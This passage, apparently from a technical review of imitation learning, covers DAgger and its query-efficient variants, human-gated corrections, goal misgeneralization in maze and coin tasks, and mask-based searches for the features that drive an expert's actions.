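DAgger cut the cost by about 8 percent with the expert that knew the future and by less than 1 percent with the others. Gawas and colleagues explain that this expert's own sessions cover a narrow range of states, so the learner's states add more. Yet this expert, which performed best itself with a cost of 1299.2, still produced the worst policies. Its answers depend on calls that haven't come in yet, and labeling more states doesn't reveal those calls to the learner. Cloning the expert that plans for five futures gave a better policy in less than a third of the training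 time. Changing the expert therefore helped far more than querying it in the learner's states, which also matters for experts who see hidden context.

### When the target is always in the same corner

Even a perfect learner with a perfectly suited expert can keep some shortcuts. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues used rewards to train a mouse to search mazes for cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Would DAgger have prevented this?

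Suppose an expert who always heads for the cheese labels every square that the learner reaches. These mazes have exactly one route between any two squares, so each label is the first step of the only route to the cheese. Because the cheese is in the corner during training, that is also the first step of the only route to the corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" therefore fit every label equally well, wherever the learner wanders and however many mazes it tries. Both rules have zero error, so both satisfy DAgger's guarantee, which covers only environments like those in training. Which rule the network learns depends on which is easier to learn.

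Querying the expert on the learner's states removes only the correlations that the learner's behavior disturbs. The learner's own braking controls the brake light, so a learner that brakes wrongly also breaks the correlation. The mouse can't move the cheese, so the cheese stays correlated with the corner. If the mouse could knock the cheese out of the corner, a clumsy learner would soon do so, the expert would direct it away from the corner, and the labels would separate the two rules. The warning lamp in the earlier example is like the cheese because the learner's behavior doesn't disturb its correlation either.

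*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) formalizes this limit for training with rewards. It calls an environment *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such an environment never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. The definition considers only optimal behavior from the start of a run, so DAgger can still gain something from states the learner reaches by mistake, as with the cheese it could knock loose.

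DAgger is more useful if the proxy fails occasionally. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 2 of 100 mazes, every route takes 20 steps, and a run ends when the mouse finds the cheese or after 200 steps. The expert's demonstrations then contain 2,000 frames, of which at most 40, or 2 percent, contradict the corner rule. A learner that follows the corner rule walks to the corner in those two mazes and stands there for the remaining 180 steps, while the expert keeps labeling the frames "leave". The learner's runs therefore contain 2,360 frames, of which 360, or 15 percent, contradict the rule. DAgger can greatly increase the share of contradictory frames in this way, but only if the training environments contain some mazes where the rule fails.

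Someone therefore has to vary the environments. In the platform game where the coin was always at the far right, Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2 percent of training levels made the agent go for it much more often. Shah and colleagues placed it anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level, and the agent learned to find it anywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept using location as a cue until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. Layout matters for DAgger too. *IndustryNav* (2025), which used a route-planning program as the expert in simulated warehouses, warns that a policy trained on only a few layouts may not transfer to unfamiliar ones.

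Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate the variation by training against an adversary that picks the environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves it away from the corner. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization, and practical versions did better than training on random environments, though not in every case. But the designer must be able to build environments where the proxy and the goal differ, and must have a reward that is correct there.

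If no such environment is available before deployment, the agent can still request help when it encounters one. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies this in the coin game, where agents request help when a measure of their uncertainty is high. This works only if the new situation raises that measure, because an agent that remains confident about heading right will not request help.

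## How much expert time do interactive methods need?

With DAgger, the expert labels every state the learner reaches, so a run of 1,000 steps requires 1,000 labels. Whether this uses the expert's time better than recording more demonstrations depends partly on how the expert's effort is measured.

### Counting whole runs

Foster and colleagues count n, the number of complete runs the expert labels. For cloning, these are demonstrations, and for DAgger, they are the learner's own runs with an expert label at every step. If R is the largest total reward a run can bring and B is the number of policies in the learner's class, then cloning with the logarithmic loss earns at most R log B / n less than the expert, up to constants. Foster and colleagues proved that interaction can't improve on this in general, even when mistakes are easy to repair.

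A small example shows why. Suppose every run stays in its starting state, and one run in n starts in a rare state. At each step there, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and the only alternative earns 0. After n labeled runs, there is a 37 percent chance that the rare state has never come up, in which case the learner has to guess what to do in it. A wrong guess loses the reward from all H steps of a run, so the average loss is about 0.37 × ½ × H/n, or 0.18 H/n. Asking questions doesn't help, because the learner can't steer into the rare state.

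Interaction does help if the learner trains a separate policy for each step of the task, but practical systems nearly always use one network for all steps. Foster and colleagues also caution that the result may not hold when the policy class does not include the expert's policy.

### Counting single labels

When the rare state does come up in this example, the expert labels it H times, and every label after the first is redundant. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore count single labels. In each round, their DAgger variant STAGGER runs the current policy, picks one state at random from that run, asks the expert about it and updates the policy immediately. For each test run, it picks one of the policies from training at random. With high probability, its loss compared with the expert is at most about

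μH log B / N

Here N is the number of queries and μ is the largest cost of a single mistake. (The earlier bounds wrote T for H and u for μ.)

In the proof for the average loss, the learner starts with all B policies as candidates, and each policy is deterministic. At every step, the learner picks a remaining candidate at random and takes its action. The expert's answer then eliminates the candidates that disagree with it. If a fraction p of the candidates agree, the learner had a probability of 1 − p of being wrong in that state, and the pool shrinks to p times its size. The pool always contains at least one policy, because the expert's policy is never eliminated. The product of p over all rounds is therefore at least 1/B, so the sum of log(1/p) is at most log B. Since 1 − p is never more than log(1/p), the learner's error rate averages at most log B / N. A run has H steps and each error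 adds at most μ to the loss, which gives the bound.

To compare this with cloning, suppose that a queried label costs C times as much as a recorded one. N queries then cost as much as CN recorded labels, or CN/H demonstrations. Substituting this for n in the cloning bound gives

- Cloning: RH log B / (CN)
- STAGGER: μH log B / N

STAGGER's bound is lower if C is less than R/μ. Because the comparison leaves out constant factors, Li and Zhang require C to be much smaller than R/μ.

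With H = R = 1,000, μ = 10, log B = 20 (about 485 million policies) and an acceptable loss of 10, cloning needs 1,000 × 20 / 10 = 2,000 demonstrations, or 2 million labels. STAGGER needs 10 × 1,000 × 20 / 10 = 20,000 labels, a hundredth as many. If a single mistake could ruin the whole run, μ would be close to R and STAGGER's advantage would disappear.

A hundredfold saving in labels may save no time if the expert is a person. Someone who operates a robot at 30 actions per second records 2 million labels in about 18.5 hours. If it takes five seconds to look at an isolated state and choose an action, 20,000 queries take about 28 hours. C is then 150, which is more than R/μ. STAGGER also needs a new run of the learner for each query, and Li and Zhang do not count these 20,000 runs. That is reasonable in a simulator but not on a robot that someone has to reset by hand.

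The theorem also requires the expert to be deterministic and to belong to the learner's policy class. In the elimination argument, one inconsistent answer from the expert could permanently eliminate the best candidate.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots with runs of 1,000 steps, using trained networks as experts. It did better than cloning and was more stable with the same number of labels, and it matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. For Walker, they suggest that querying would be worthwhile even at three times the cost per label. A factor of three is far from a factor of 100, but the bounds describe worst cases. The conditions were also favorable, since the learner had the same network architecture as the expert.

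Combining demonstrations and queries can work better than either alone. Li and Zhang illustrate this with an agent on the edge of a cliff. A clone learns to stay on the edge, but one kind of mistake takes it to a rest area that the demonstrations never show, and it gets stuck there. STAGGER could query the expert about the rest area, but its early policies keep falling off the cliff before they reach it. Their hybrid, WARM-STAGGER, first keeps only the policies that agree with the demonstrations, so it then needs just a few queries. On the simulated robots, where each query counted twice as much toward the budget as a recorded label, the hybrid beat both alternatives when demonstrations made up a suitable share of the budget.

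### When the robot decides to ask

STAGGER chooses its expert queries at random, but a robot might save more expert time by asking only when it needs help. SafeDAgger, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), trains a second network to predict whether the learner can safely continue. If the network predicts that it can't, the expert takes over and provides new labels for the dataset. In simulated driving, SafeDAgger needed fewer queries than DAgger.

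The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a later method, *ThriftyDAgger* (2021). The robot asks for help in novel states, where several separately trained policies disagree, and in risky states, where it estimates a low chance of completing the task. The designer sets a target for how often it asks. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) criticizes such targets because they don't fall as the learner improves. The method it proposes instead learns to predict when a human would intervene, so requests become rarer as training continues.

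Disagreement between policies is an imperfect sign of novelty, since a familiar state can have several good actions. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, measure novelty directly. Their method, CRSAIL, works as follows:

1. Clone the expert, run the clone, and measure the distance from each state it visits to the fifth-nearest state with an expert label.
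2. Set a threshold that a chosen share of these distances exceed.
3. Run the learner for a whole episode, then ask the expert only about states beyond the threshold.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat with the same threshold.

Step 2 comes from *conformal prediction*, which uses a calibration sample to set a threshold that a known share of new cases will exceed. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply here because the policy keeps changing. In the main experiments the share is 93 or 95 percent, so the robot asks about nearly everything at first. It asks less often as more of the states it visits are close to a labeled one.

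Firouzkouhi and colleagues report up to 96 percent fewer expert queries than DAgger. But they measured this over a fixed length of training, and DAgger keeps requesting a label for every step long after the learner has matched the expert. It is fairer to compare how many queries a learner needs to reach 95 percent of the expert's reward. The table averages their results over five starting dataset sizes.

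| Task | DAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 2,322 | 796 | 364 | 252 |
| Pushing a cylinder to a target | 488 | 298 | 884 | 219 |
| Hopper | 3,714 | 2,129 | 1,505 | 2,338 |

EnsembleDAgger also relies on disagreement between policies. By this measure, CRSAIL saves 89, 55 and 37 percent of DAgger's queries. The averages leave out runs that never reached the target. This makes ThriftyDAgger look better, because on the pushing task only one run in five reached the target from the largest starting dataset. The averages also leave out the 1,000 to 20,000 labels in the starting demonstrations. On the pushing task, even the smallest starting set was several times larger than the number of queries saved. Hopper is hard for CRSAIL because the expert often falls after a few hops, so being close to the expert's states doesn't mean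 the learner is doing well. The experts were trained networks, so these results don't measure human effort.

None of these tasks contained a known shortcut, and a learner that relies on one may not query the expert at the right moments. The demonstrations in the brake-light example include a few frames with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, so a rule based on the fifth-nearest state could skip such frames as familiar, even though they contradict the shortcut. A rule based on disagreement between policies also fails if all of them have learned to follow the light.

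Another option is to monitor the robot's progress on the task instead of its uncertainty. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a pretrained model to estimate that progress from video. The robot requests help if progress drops sharply over the last 75 steps or shows no upward trend over the last 225. A human then controls the robot for the rest of the run.

Li and colleagues compared Reward-DAgger on four real-robot tasks with ThriftyDAgger and with Diff-DAgger, which derives its uncertainty from the policy's own training loss. After two rounds of corrections, average success without help rose from 49 to 64 percent with Reward-DAgger, compared with 53 percent for ThriftyDAgger and 55 percent for Diff-DAgger. Each task's success rate comes from 20 runs, so small differences on single tasks mean little. The two older methods often interrupted runs that were going well, especially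 in early rounds. To measure this waste, Li and colleagues divide the success rate with help available by 1 plus the share of runs in which the robot asks for help. A robot that always succeeds but asks in every run scores 0.5. Reward-DAgger had the highest score in most comparisons, but it reacts only after something has gone wrong. A robot can fail to grasp an object for several seconds before it asks for help, which Li and colleagues say limits the method's use where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse.

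### When the human decides to step in

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the learner and takes over when they think it necessary. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (*HG-DAgger*, 2018) designed it because DAgger asks people to give the right action while they are not fully in control. A driver who turns the wheel and feels the car respond late, or not at all, is likely to give worse labels. The researchers found that HG-DAgger did better than both DAgger and cloning in simulated and real driving. However, the person has to watch all the time, and a count of labels doesn't include that time.

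A human taking over also weakens the evidence against a shortcut, as sharing control did in the brake-light example. Once the human brakes, the light comes on, so only the first frame of the episode contradicts the light-copying rule. Giving corrections extra weight in training can partly offset this.

People also react late. If a person takes 0.3 seconds to react and the robot takes 30 actions per second, nine frames pass before the correction begins. Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, found that such delays matter most when the robot is moving dynamically. In the experiment, a person teleoperated a four-legged robot to try to scoop up three balls with a net. With EnsembleDAgger, the robot kept control early on, so the person exaggerated their commands to get it back. Control then switched suddenly, and the robot hit walls. A second method mixed the person's and the robot's actions but added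 rapid random noise, which shook the camera image until the operator felt motion sick. Both methods were so tiring that Kobayashi stopped after one trial of each.

CubeDAgger also mixes the actions, but its noise changes more slowly. The operator completed three trials of 30 minutes each, and the final policies scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. Kobayashi adds that people can't always pick the best action in a fast-moving task, so the labels remain noisy.

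CRSAIL avoids reaction delays by collecting the expert's labels after the run ends. But Li and Zhang note that experts can be inconsistent when they label states in retrospect, a problem that live takeovers can reduce.

*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on human burden. In the study, 14 novices corrected a robot arm using two methods. HG-DAgger gave the person full control during a correction, while BlenDAgger had the robot carry out a weighted mix of the person's action and its own. The person's action got more weight when they pushed harder, when the two actions differed, or when the robot was in unfamiliar states.

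Novices finished faster with BlenDAgger and spent fewer steps intervening. The data were about 13 times more likely if the methods differed in completion time than if they didn't. For intervention steps, the ratio was about 20. Participants' questionnaire ratings of workload were inconclusive, so fewer corrections may not feel like less work, but 14 people are too few to settle this.

The skill of the person giving corrections mattered a great deal. Training on the novices' HG-DAgger corrections reduced success to zero on a task that required scooping almonds into a bag without spilling any. Smith and colleagues also collected corrections themselves, in five rounds of 15 episodes. With their corrections, success on the almond task reached 15 percent with HG-DAgger and 50 percent with BlenDAgger. On a task that required putting a can in a cupboard, it reached 40 and 70 percent. Hours of correction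 and numbers of queries are therefore incomplete measures of expert input, because the quality of corrections can vary widely.

### Corrections to a model that stays fixed

The methods above retrain the policy. Guo and colleagues instead keep the large model fixed and train their small correction module while the operator is still working.

The proof that the module shouldn't receive the large model's intended action takes only a few lines. Let b be that action, h the operator's action, and x everything else that the module sees. The module Δ has to predict the difference h − b, so its error is

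Δ(b, x) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(b, x)] − h

Each module Δ defines a complete policy, f(b, x) = b + Δ(b, x), and the right-hand side is the error that f makes in cloning the operator. Each such policy also determines one module, Δ = f − b, because b is among the inputs. So for any dataset and any loss applied to this error, training the module and cloning the operator have the same minimum, and the best module corresponds to the best clone. The module is relearning the whole task from a few corrections, in the situations where a far larger model has failed.

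The theorem allows the module to be any function of its inputs, which limits what the theorem can explain. If b depends only on x, an unlimited module could compute b from x and cancel it without receiving it as an input. Withholding b helps because a small module can't easily reproduce a large model's output. The theorem identifies the shortcut, but measuring how much harm it does requires an experiment.

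In the working system, the module receives camera images, the robot's joint positions, the time step, and the length but not the direction of the large model's intended step. Operators slow down for fine adjustments, and the module would learn to move slowly too, so Guo and colleagues make each training label follow the operator's path but keep the large model's step length. They train the module after every episode in which the operator took over, and a penalty on large corrections keeps its corrections close to zero in states where nobody intervened.

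They tested these choices in a simulated competition task where a robot attaches a soft thermal pad to a target area. The large model was π0.5.

| Version | Success | Overlap with the target area |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With the full module | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| Module also receives the intended action | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| Module without the correction for pace | 77.5% | 47.3% |

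With the intended action as input, the gripper often hovered over the target and made small adjustments until time ran out. Guo and colleagues report ten trials per figure, but ten trials can't give 57.5 percent, so they presumably ran ten at each of four target positions. With 40 trials, the gap between 95 and 40 percent is far too large to be chance. The drop from 57.5 to 40 percent could be chance, and the overlap with the target improved. The experiment is good evidence that the extra input makes the module worse, but weak evidence that the robot then does worse than it would with no module.

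A second experiment measured human time on a real robot arm that had to push three kinds of plug into a power strip. The starting model had learned from five hours of demonstrations, and each method then received two more hours of human work. HG-DAgger retrained the model with human corrections from those two hours. HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method, used the two hours for demonstrations and then trained on the robot with a reward for success.

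| Method | USB | Two-pin | Three-pin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10.0% |
| HG-DAgger | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20.0% |
| HIL-SERL | 0% | 10% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Correction module | 40% | 50% | 70% | 53.3% |

Each method had ten trials per plug, so one more success raises the success rate for that plug by ten percentage points. Over all three plugs, the module succeeded 16 times in 30 and HG-DAgger 6 times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Two hours of corrections therefore worked much better for training a small module than for a full retraining, at least on this task. But the methods differ in several ways, including the fixed base model, the continual updates and the correction for pace. Guo and colleagues did not repeat the plug test with the intended action as an input, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from removing the shortcut.

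## How do targeted interventions find the features an expert responds to?

Guo and colleagues could withhold the misleading input because they already knew which one it was, but usually nobody knows. Along with their diagnosis of causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues proposed a method for identifying the misleading input. It trains a single network to represent a policy for every possible set of features, then uses a small number of interventions to choose among those policies.

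### One network for every mask

Write the observation as n separate features, X = (X₁, …, Xₙ). Each feature either influences the expert's action or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. A string of n bits, the *mask* G, describes each one. Gᵢ = 1 means that an arrow runs from feature i to the action, and Gᵢ = 0 means that there is no arrow. Training a separate network for each mask is easy with three features and hopeless with thirty, so de Haan and colleagues train a single network f:

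π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so every feature with Gᵢ = 0 reaches the network as a zero. The network also receives G itself, because otherwise it couldn't tell a hidden feature from a visible one whose value happens to be zero. During training, a coin flip for each feature picks the mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever remains visible. The loss is the ordinary cloning loss, averaged over masks:

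E_G [ ℓ(f([X ⊙ G, G]), A) ]

After training, each choice of G gives a cloned policy that can use only the features in G, so some of these policies can use the brake light and others can't.

### Why the mask has to be right

Under the faithfulness assumption, a learner can match the expert on P(A | do(X)) for every X and A only if it has the expert's graph. The proof shows that when all features are set by intervention, the features independent of the action are exactly those with no arrow to it, since faithfulness rules out coincidental independence. Two models that agree on P(A | do(X)) therefore have the same graph.

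An expert who turns left when exactly one of two lamps is lit would violate faithfulness. If someone sets each lamp by a coin flip, the expert turns left half the time whether a given lamp is on or off, so each lamp looks irrelevant by itself even though both matter.

The proposition also requires agreement in every state, but a real search can test only some states. The correct mask is necessary but not sufficient, because a policy given the right features can still respond to them badly.

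### Asking the expert where the masks disagree

De Haan and colleagues give two search procedures. The first questions the expert:

1. Set a weight wᵢ for each feature to zero, which makes all masks equally likely.
2. Run a mixture of the masked policies in the environment and record the states it reaches.
3. Compute a disagreement score for each state.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in the states with the highest scores.
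5. Draw a mask from the current distribution p(G) and compute its policy's average loss on the expert's answers.
6. Fit the weights by linear regression to all the masks and losses so far, update p(G), and go back to step 5.
7. After N rounds, return the most probable mask.

The disagreement score of a state is

D(X) = E_G [ KL(π_G(X) ‖ π_mix(X)) ]

Here π_mix is the average prediction over all masks. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. A state where all the masked policies agree scores zero, and the expert's answer there would not help choose a mask.

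Only step 4 takes expert time, because steps 5 and 6 reuse the expert's stored answers. Unlike DAgger, which trains the policy on the expert's new labels, this method uses the answers only to select one of the policies it has already trained.

Step 6 avoids having to score every mask. In Hopper, the observation has 11 ordinary features and 3 that record the previous action, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 masks. De Haan and colleagues assume that a mask's score is roughly a sum, b + Σ wᵢGᵢ, which they call a linear energy. The probability of a mask then splits into separate factors:

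p(G) = exp(Σ wᵢGᵢ/τ) / Σ_G′ exp(Σ wᵢG′ᵢ/τ) = Πᵢ exp(wᵢGᵢ/τ) / (1 + exp(wᵢ/τ))

So the search keeps each feature independently, with probability σ(wᵢ/τ) = 1/(1 + exp(−wᵢ/τ)). The temperature τ controls how quickly the search commits itself. The most probable mask contains exactly the features with positive weights, and 15 numbers do the work of 16,384. (The published pseudocode fits the weights to the loss itself. The loss needs a minus sign, or the search would prefer the worst masks.)

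A sum can't represent every interaction between features. For example, either of two features might be enough on its own, and a policy that uses both might do slightly worse than a policy that uses one. Both features still get positive weights, so the search keeps both.

### Eight masks for one driver

Suppose the brake-light example has a third feature, the color of the road, which varies at random, and the demonstrations consist of 100 frames. In 10 frames, a pedestrian is ahead, the light is on and the driver brakes. In the other 90, the road is clear, the light is off and the driver doesn't brake. The sample contains no frame where braking has just started or stopped. More than a third of random samples of this size would also lack such a frame.

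The bits in the table stand for pedestrian, light and color, in that order. The probabilities are illustrative and assume that a policy that sees both the pedestrian and the light assigns equal probability to both answers when the two conflict, since it has never seen such a conflict. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the policy assigned to the expert's answer.

| Mask | Visible features | Fits the demonstrations | Probability of braking with a pedestrian ahead and the light off | Loss if the expert answers "brake" |
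|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | None | No | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 001 | Color | No | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 010 | Light | Yes | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 011 | Light, color | Yes | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100 | Pedestrian | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 101 | Pedestrian, color | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 110 | Pedestrian, light | Yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 111 | All three | Yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Six masks fit the demonstrations, so held-out frames of the same kind can't distinguish them. But when the learner drives in a simulator and a pedestrian steps out, the light is still off because the learner hasn't braked yet. The expert labels this state "brake". Fitting the weights to the negatives of all eight losses gives 3.1 for the pedestrian, −1.5 for the light and 0 for the color. With τ = 1, the search now keeps the pedestrian with probability 0.96, the light with 0.18 and the color with 0.50.

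One answer is therefore enough to keep the pedestrian feature and drop the light. It doesn't determine whether to keep the color, but the policies for masks 100 and 101 take the same action in every state, so the car drives equally well with either.

The disagreement score is less reliable in this example. The frame with the light off scores 0.39, but an ordinary frame with a pedestrian and the light on scores 0.42, even though the six masks that fit make the same prediction there. The ordinary frame scores higher because the average includes two masks that exclude both cues and so rarely predict braking. Averaging over only the six masks that fit gives 0.42 for the frame with the light off and 0 for the ordinary frame. Querying several states at once makes the search less likely to miss the useful one.

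De Haan and colleagues also tried a version of the training that more often draws masks that fit the demonstrations and use fewer features. This version helped early in the search on MountainCar, but it made little difference on Hopper and became hard to train as the number of features grew.

### Running the policies instead

The second procedure needs no answers from the expert. It draws a mask, runs the policy with that mask for a whole episode, and records the total reward, so it doesn't need a reward at each step. It then fits the weights to all the masks and rewards so far and draws the next mask from the updated distribution.

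The total reward measures how well a policy performs, so it can replace the expert's answers only if the expert was performing well. If a driver always slows down to look at billboards and the reward increases with speed, the search will drop billboards from the graph. An engineer may want that result, but the graph will no longer show everything the driver responds to.

Trial runs can also be dangerous. At the start, each feature has a 50 percent chance of being hidden, so about half of the first policies in the driving example would get no information about pedestrians. The procedure therefore suits simulators or tasks where failure does little harm.

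### Results on the 2019 benchmarks

Both procedures found the correct mask on MountainCar and Hopper. In the 2018 workshop version, de Haan and colleagues reported that trying MountainCar's eight masks in random order took about four runs on average to find the correct one, which keeps position and velocity but drops the previous action. Trying the masks that best fit the demonstrations first took two runs, and adding the preference for fewer features identified the correct mask without any runs. On Hopper, the correct mask ranked 743rd of 16,384 by fit, so the search relied mostly on interventions to find it.

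Running the policies for tens of episodes brought the reward close to that of a clone that never saw the previous action. De Haan and colleagues compared this search with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses trial runs to train a policy to behave so much like the expert that a second network can't distinguish the two. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper to match the search, but the comparison favors the search because GAIL doesn't use the reward. GAIL also learned about equally well with and without the previous action in its input, which suggests that the shortcut doesn't harm it.

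The savings in expert queries were larger. The workshop experiments used fewer than 20 queries on MountainCar and about 140 on Hopper. DAgger needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards from the same confounded input. The search had an advantage, though, because the previous action had its own entries in the feature list, and the search only had to switch them off. DAgger doesn't depend on the features being separate, and its labels also train the policy to act in unfamiliar states. Even with the correct mask, the query search closed only part of the gap to a clone without the shortcut. Running the policies led to higher final rewards than the query search, as did GAIL on Hopper.

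De Haan and colleagues also tested whether random masking alone is enough. They trained the network on random masks and then let it see every feature. This is a form of *dropout*, the common technique of hiding random inputs during training. It did better than plain cloning on MountainCar and Hopper but clearly worse than choosing a mask.

The Atari games needed an extra step because a single pixel is not a meaningful feature. De Haan and colleagues trained a *β-VAE*, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (30 for Pong and Enduro, 50 for UpNDown), with a penalty that encourages each number to describe a different aspect of the image. Compression alone reduced the reward somewhat. The search by trial runs did as well on Pong and UpNDown as a clone that used the same compression but never saw the digit, and it clearly improved on the confused clone in Enduro.

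In Pong, they also checked what the search had discarded by replacing the numbers marked as nuisances with random values and turning the result back into a picture. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the digit changed or became unreadable. When they used a random mask of the same size instead, the ball and paddles changed too.

Expert queries didn't help on any of the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues explain that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward, since two quite different policies can both be optimal. A player who moves the paddle slightly earlier than the expert takes a different action in many frames but may still return every ball.

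### When one feature mixes cause and nuisance

A mask can remove a nuisance variable only if that variable has its own entries in the input. Suppose p represents the pedestrian and l the light, but the learner receives p + l and p − l. The learner needs both numbers to recover p, but with both it can also recover l, so no mask can keep the pedestrian and remove the light.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by applying a fixed random rotation to the three MountainCar features, so that each new feature mixed all three old ones. They gave each search 30 episodes or 20 expert queries. Scores closer to zero are better.

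| Search | Separate features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| Trial runs | −137 | −145 |
| Expert queries | −140 | −165 |

The query search lost 25 points, while the search by trial runs lost only 8. The table doesn't show the spread between runs, so the 8-point loss could be due to chance.

A retest on more games suggests that good features are hard to get from images. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the image version of the method for *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, because the public code covered only MountainCar. With standard β-VAE features, the policies predicted the expert's actions no better than chance. Prediction improved only after the team trained the features both to reconstruct the image and to predict actions.

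Park and colleagues then ran 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen as a digit. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, the masked policies averaged 71.7 and plain cloning 73.2. This comparison left out the interventions, so it tested only the features and the random masks. In a second experiment on six games, they added 100 episodes of trial runs, and the scores rose slightly. Their own method, which hides whole objects at random during training and needs no trial runs, still scored higher in most of the six. The 2019 result on three games therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the compression separates the digit from the rest of the picture.

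### A search over 153,600 features

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the search by trial runs to a newer kind of robot policy, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which predicts 100 future actions at once from camera images. In the simulated task, one robot arm picks up a red cube and passes it to another arm. Six other cubes stood in fixed places in every training scene, and the researchers removed them for the test. Their version of ACT, Causal-ACT, masks the features that an ordinary image network produces, then uses 50 episodes to choose a mask.

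| Policy | Successful transfers after removing the six cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| Causal-ACT, mask from the search | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, all features visible | 2% |

Each figure averages three training runs with 50 test episodes each. With the six cubes present, ACT succeeded in 89 percent of episodes and Causal-ACT in 96 percent. ACT did better than Causal-ACT on the test, at 91 percent, when it learned from demonstrations that evenly varied the number, color and position of the extra cubes. But someone must know what to vary and must record the demonstrations.

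The improvement from 23 to 82 percent is large, but the search probably did not find the causes of the expert's actions. The mask has 153,600 entries, and 50 episodes can't determine a separate weight for each. Even a random mask doubled ACT's success, so much of the benefit came from training with hidden features. The search may only have found a good mask among the few it tried. The 2 percent result is consistent with this explanation. With so many coin flips, nearly every training mask hides between 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the features, so the network never learned to act with all of them visible.

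Chen and colleagues also argue that the features needn't be separate. They prove that the action is a well-defined function of its causes even if the features influence one another. This proof doesn't solve the problem in the rotation test, where a single entry contains both a cause and a nuisance, so a mask has to keep or drop both.

### What the learner can't disturb

Like DAgger, the search can test only correlations that the learner's behavior disturbs. That was enough in the 2019 tasks, where the nuisance feature recorded the learner's own previous action. In the example of the warning lamp switched on by a pedestrian sensor, a policy that relies on the lamp and one that relies on the view of the road would have zero disagreement and equal rewards, so neither procedure could choose between them.

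A person could darken the lamp in a recorded image to create the missing state, then ask the expert what to do. This is much closer to a true intervention on the features than a trial run is. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead control how each demonstration starts, which requires neither expert queries nor a reward.

### Asking people to name the features

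Chen and colleagues leave real robots to future work. Guo and colleagues note that each kind of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and that no fix has been shown to work for another kind. Some work on real robots avoids the search by having the teacher point out what matters. In *RECON* (2024), a person attaches small beacons to the relevant objects before demonstrating a task, and the robot tracks the beacons' positions. In simulations and an experiment on a real robot, this reduced the number of demonstrations and the total teaching time. *CIVIL* (2025) adds spoken or written explanations to such markers, and software erases the markers from the recorded images so that the robot doesn't depend on them. Attaching markers for a coffee-making task took users less than 15 seconds, about as long as three expert queries at five seconds each.

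This works for objects a person can touch, but people are not always good at listing what they respond to. In a pilot study for *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), none of the five users correctly identified the features that mattered for a task. Two included irrelevant features, such as an object's color when only its shape mattered, because they weren't sure how each feature would affect the robot. The other three left out relevant ones because they couldn't imagine how future scenes might differ. Showing users altered versions of a scene helped them see which features could vary.

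*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) combines the two approaches for a related problem, learning a reward from a person's preferences. The robot chooses the question whose answer should be most informative, and it can direct the person's attention to particular features, such as how close a cup of coffee passes to a laptop. The experiments used simulated people, who considered exactly the features the robot pointed out, but the real people in the pilot study were less predictable.

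## Can those features be found without questioning the expert?

Some learners can't question an expert or safely run trials. A program that learns from hospital records can't have the doctors see past patients again, and it wouldn't be allowed to experiment on new ones. It has to find the causes of the doctors' actions in the records, perhaps with extra information that is easier to get than an expert's answers.

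### Why recordings alone mislead causal discovery

*Causal discovery* means inferring a causal graph from data. A standard method, the PC algorithm, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables become independent once we know the values of some others, then works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can. The direction is often hard to recover. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives the example of rain and slippery pavement, where an arrow from pavement to rain can fit the statistics even though slippery pavement doesn't cause rain. In imitation learning, the expert sees the observation before acting, so the direction is clear and the only open question is which features have an arrow to the action.

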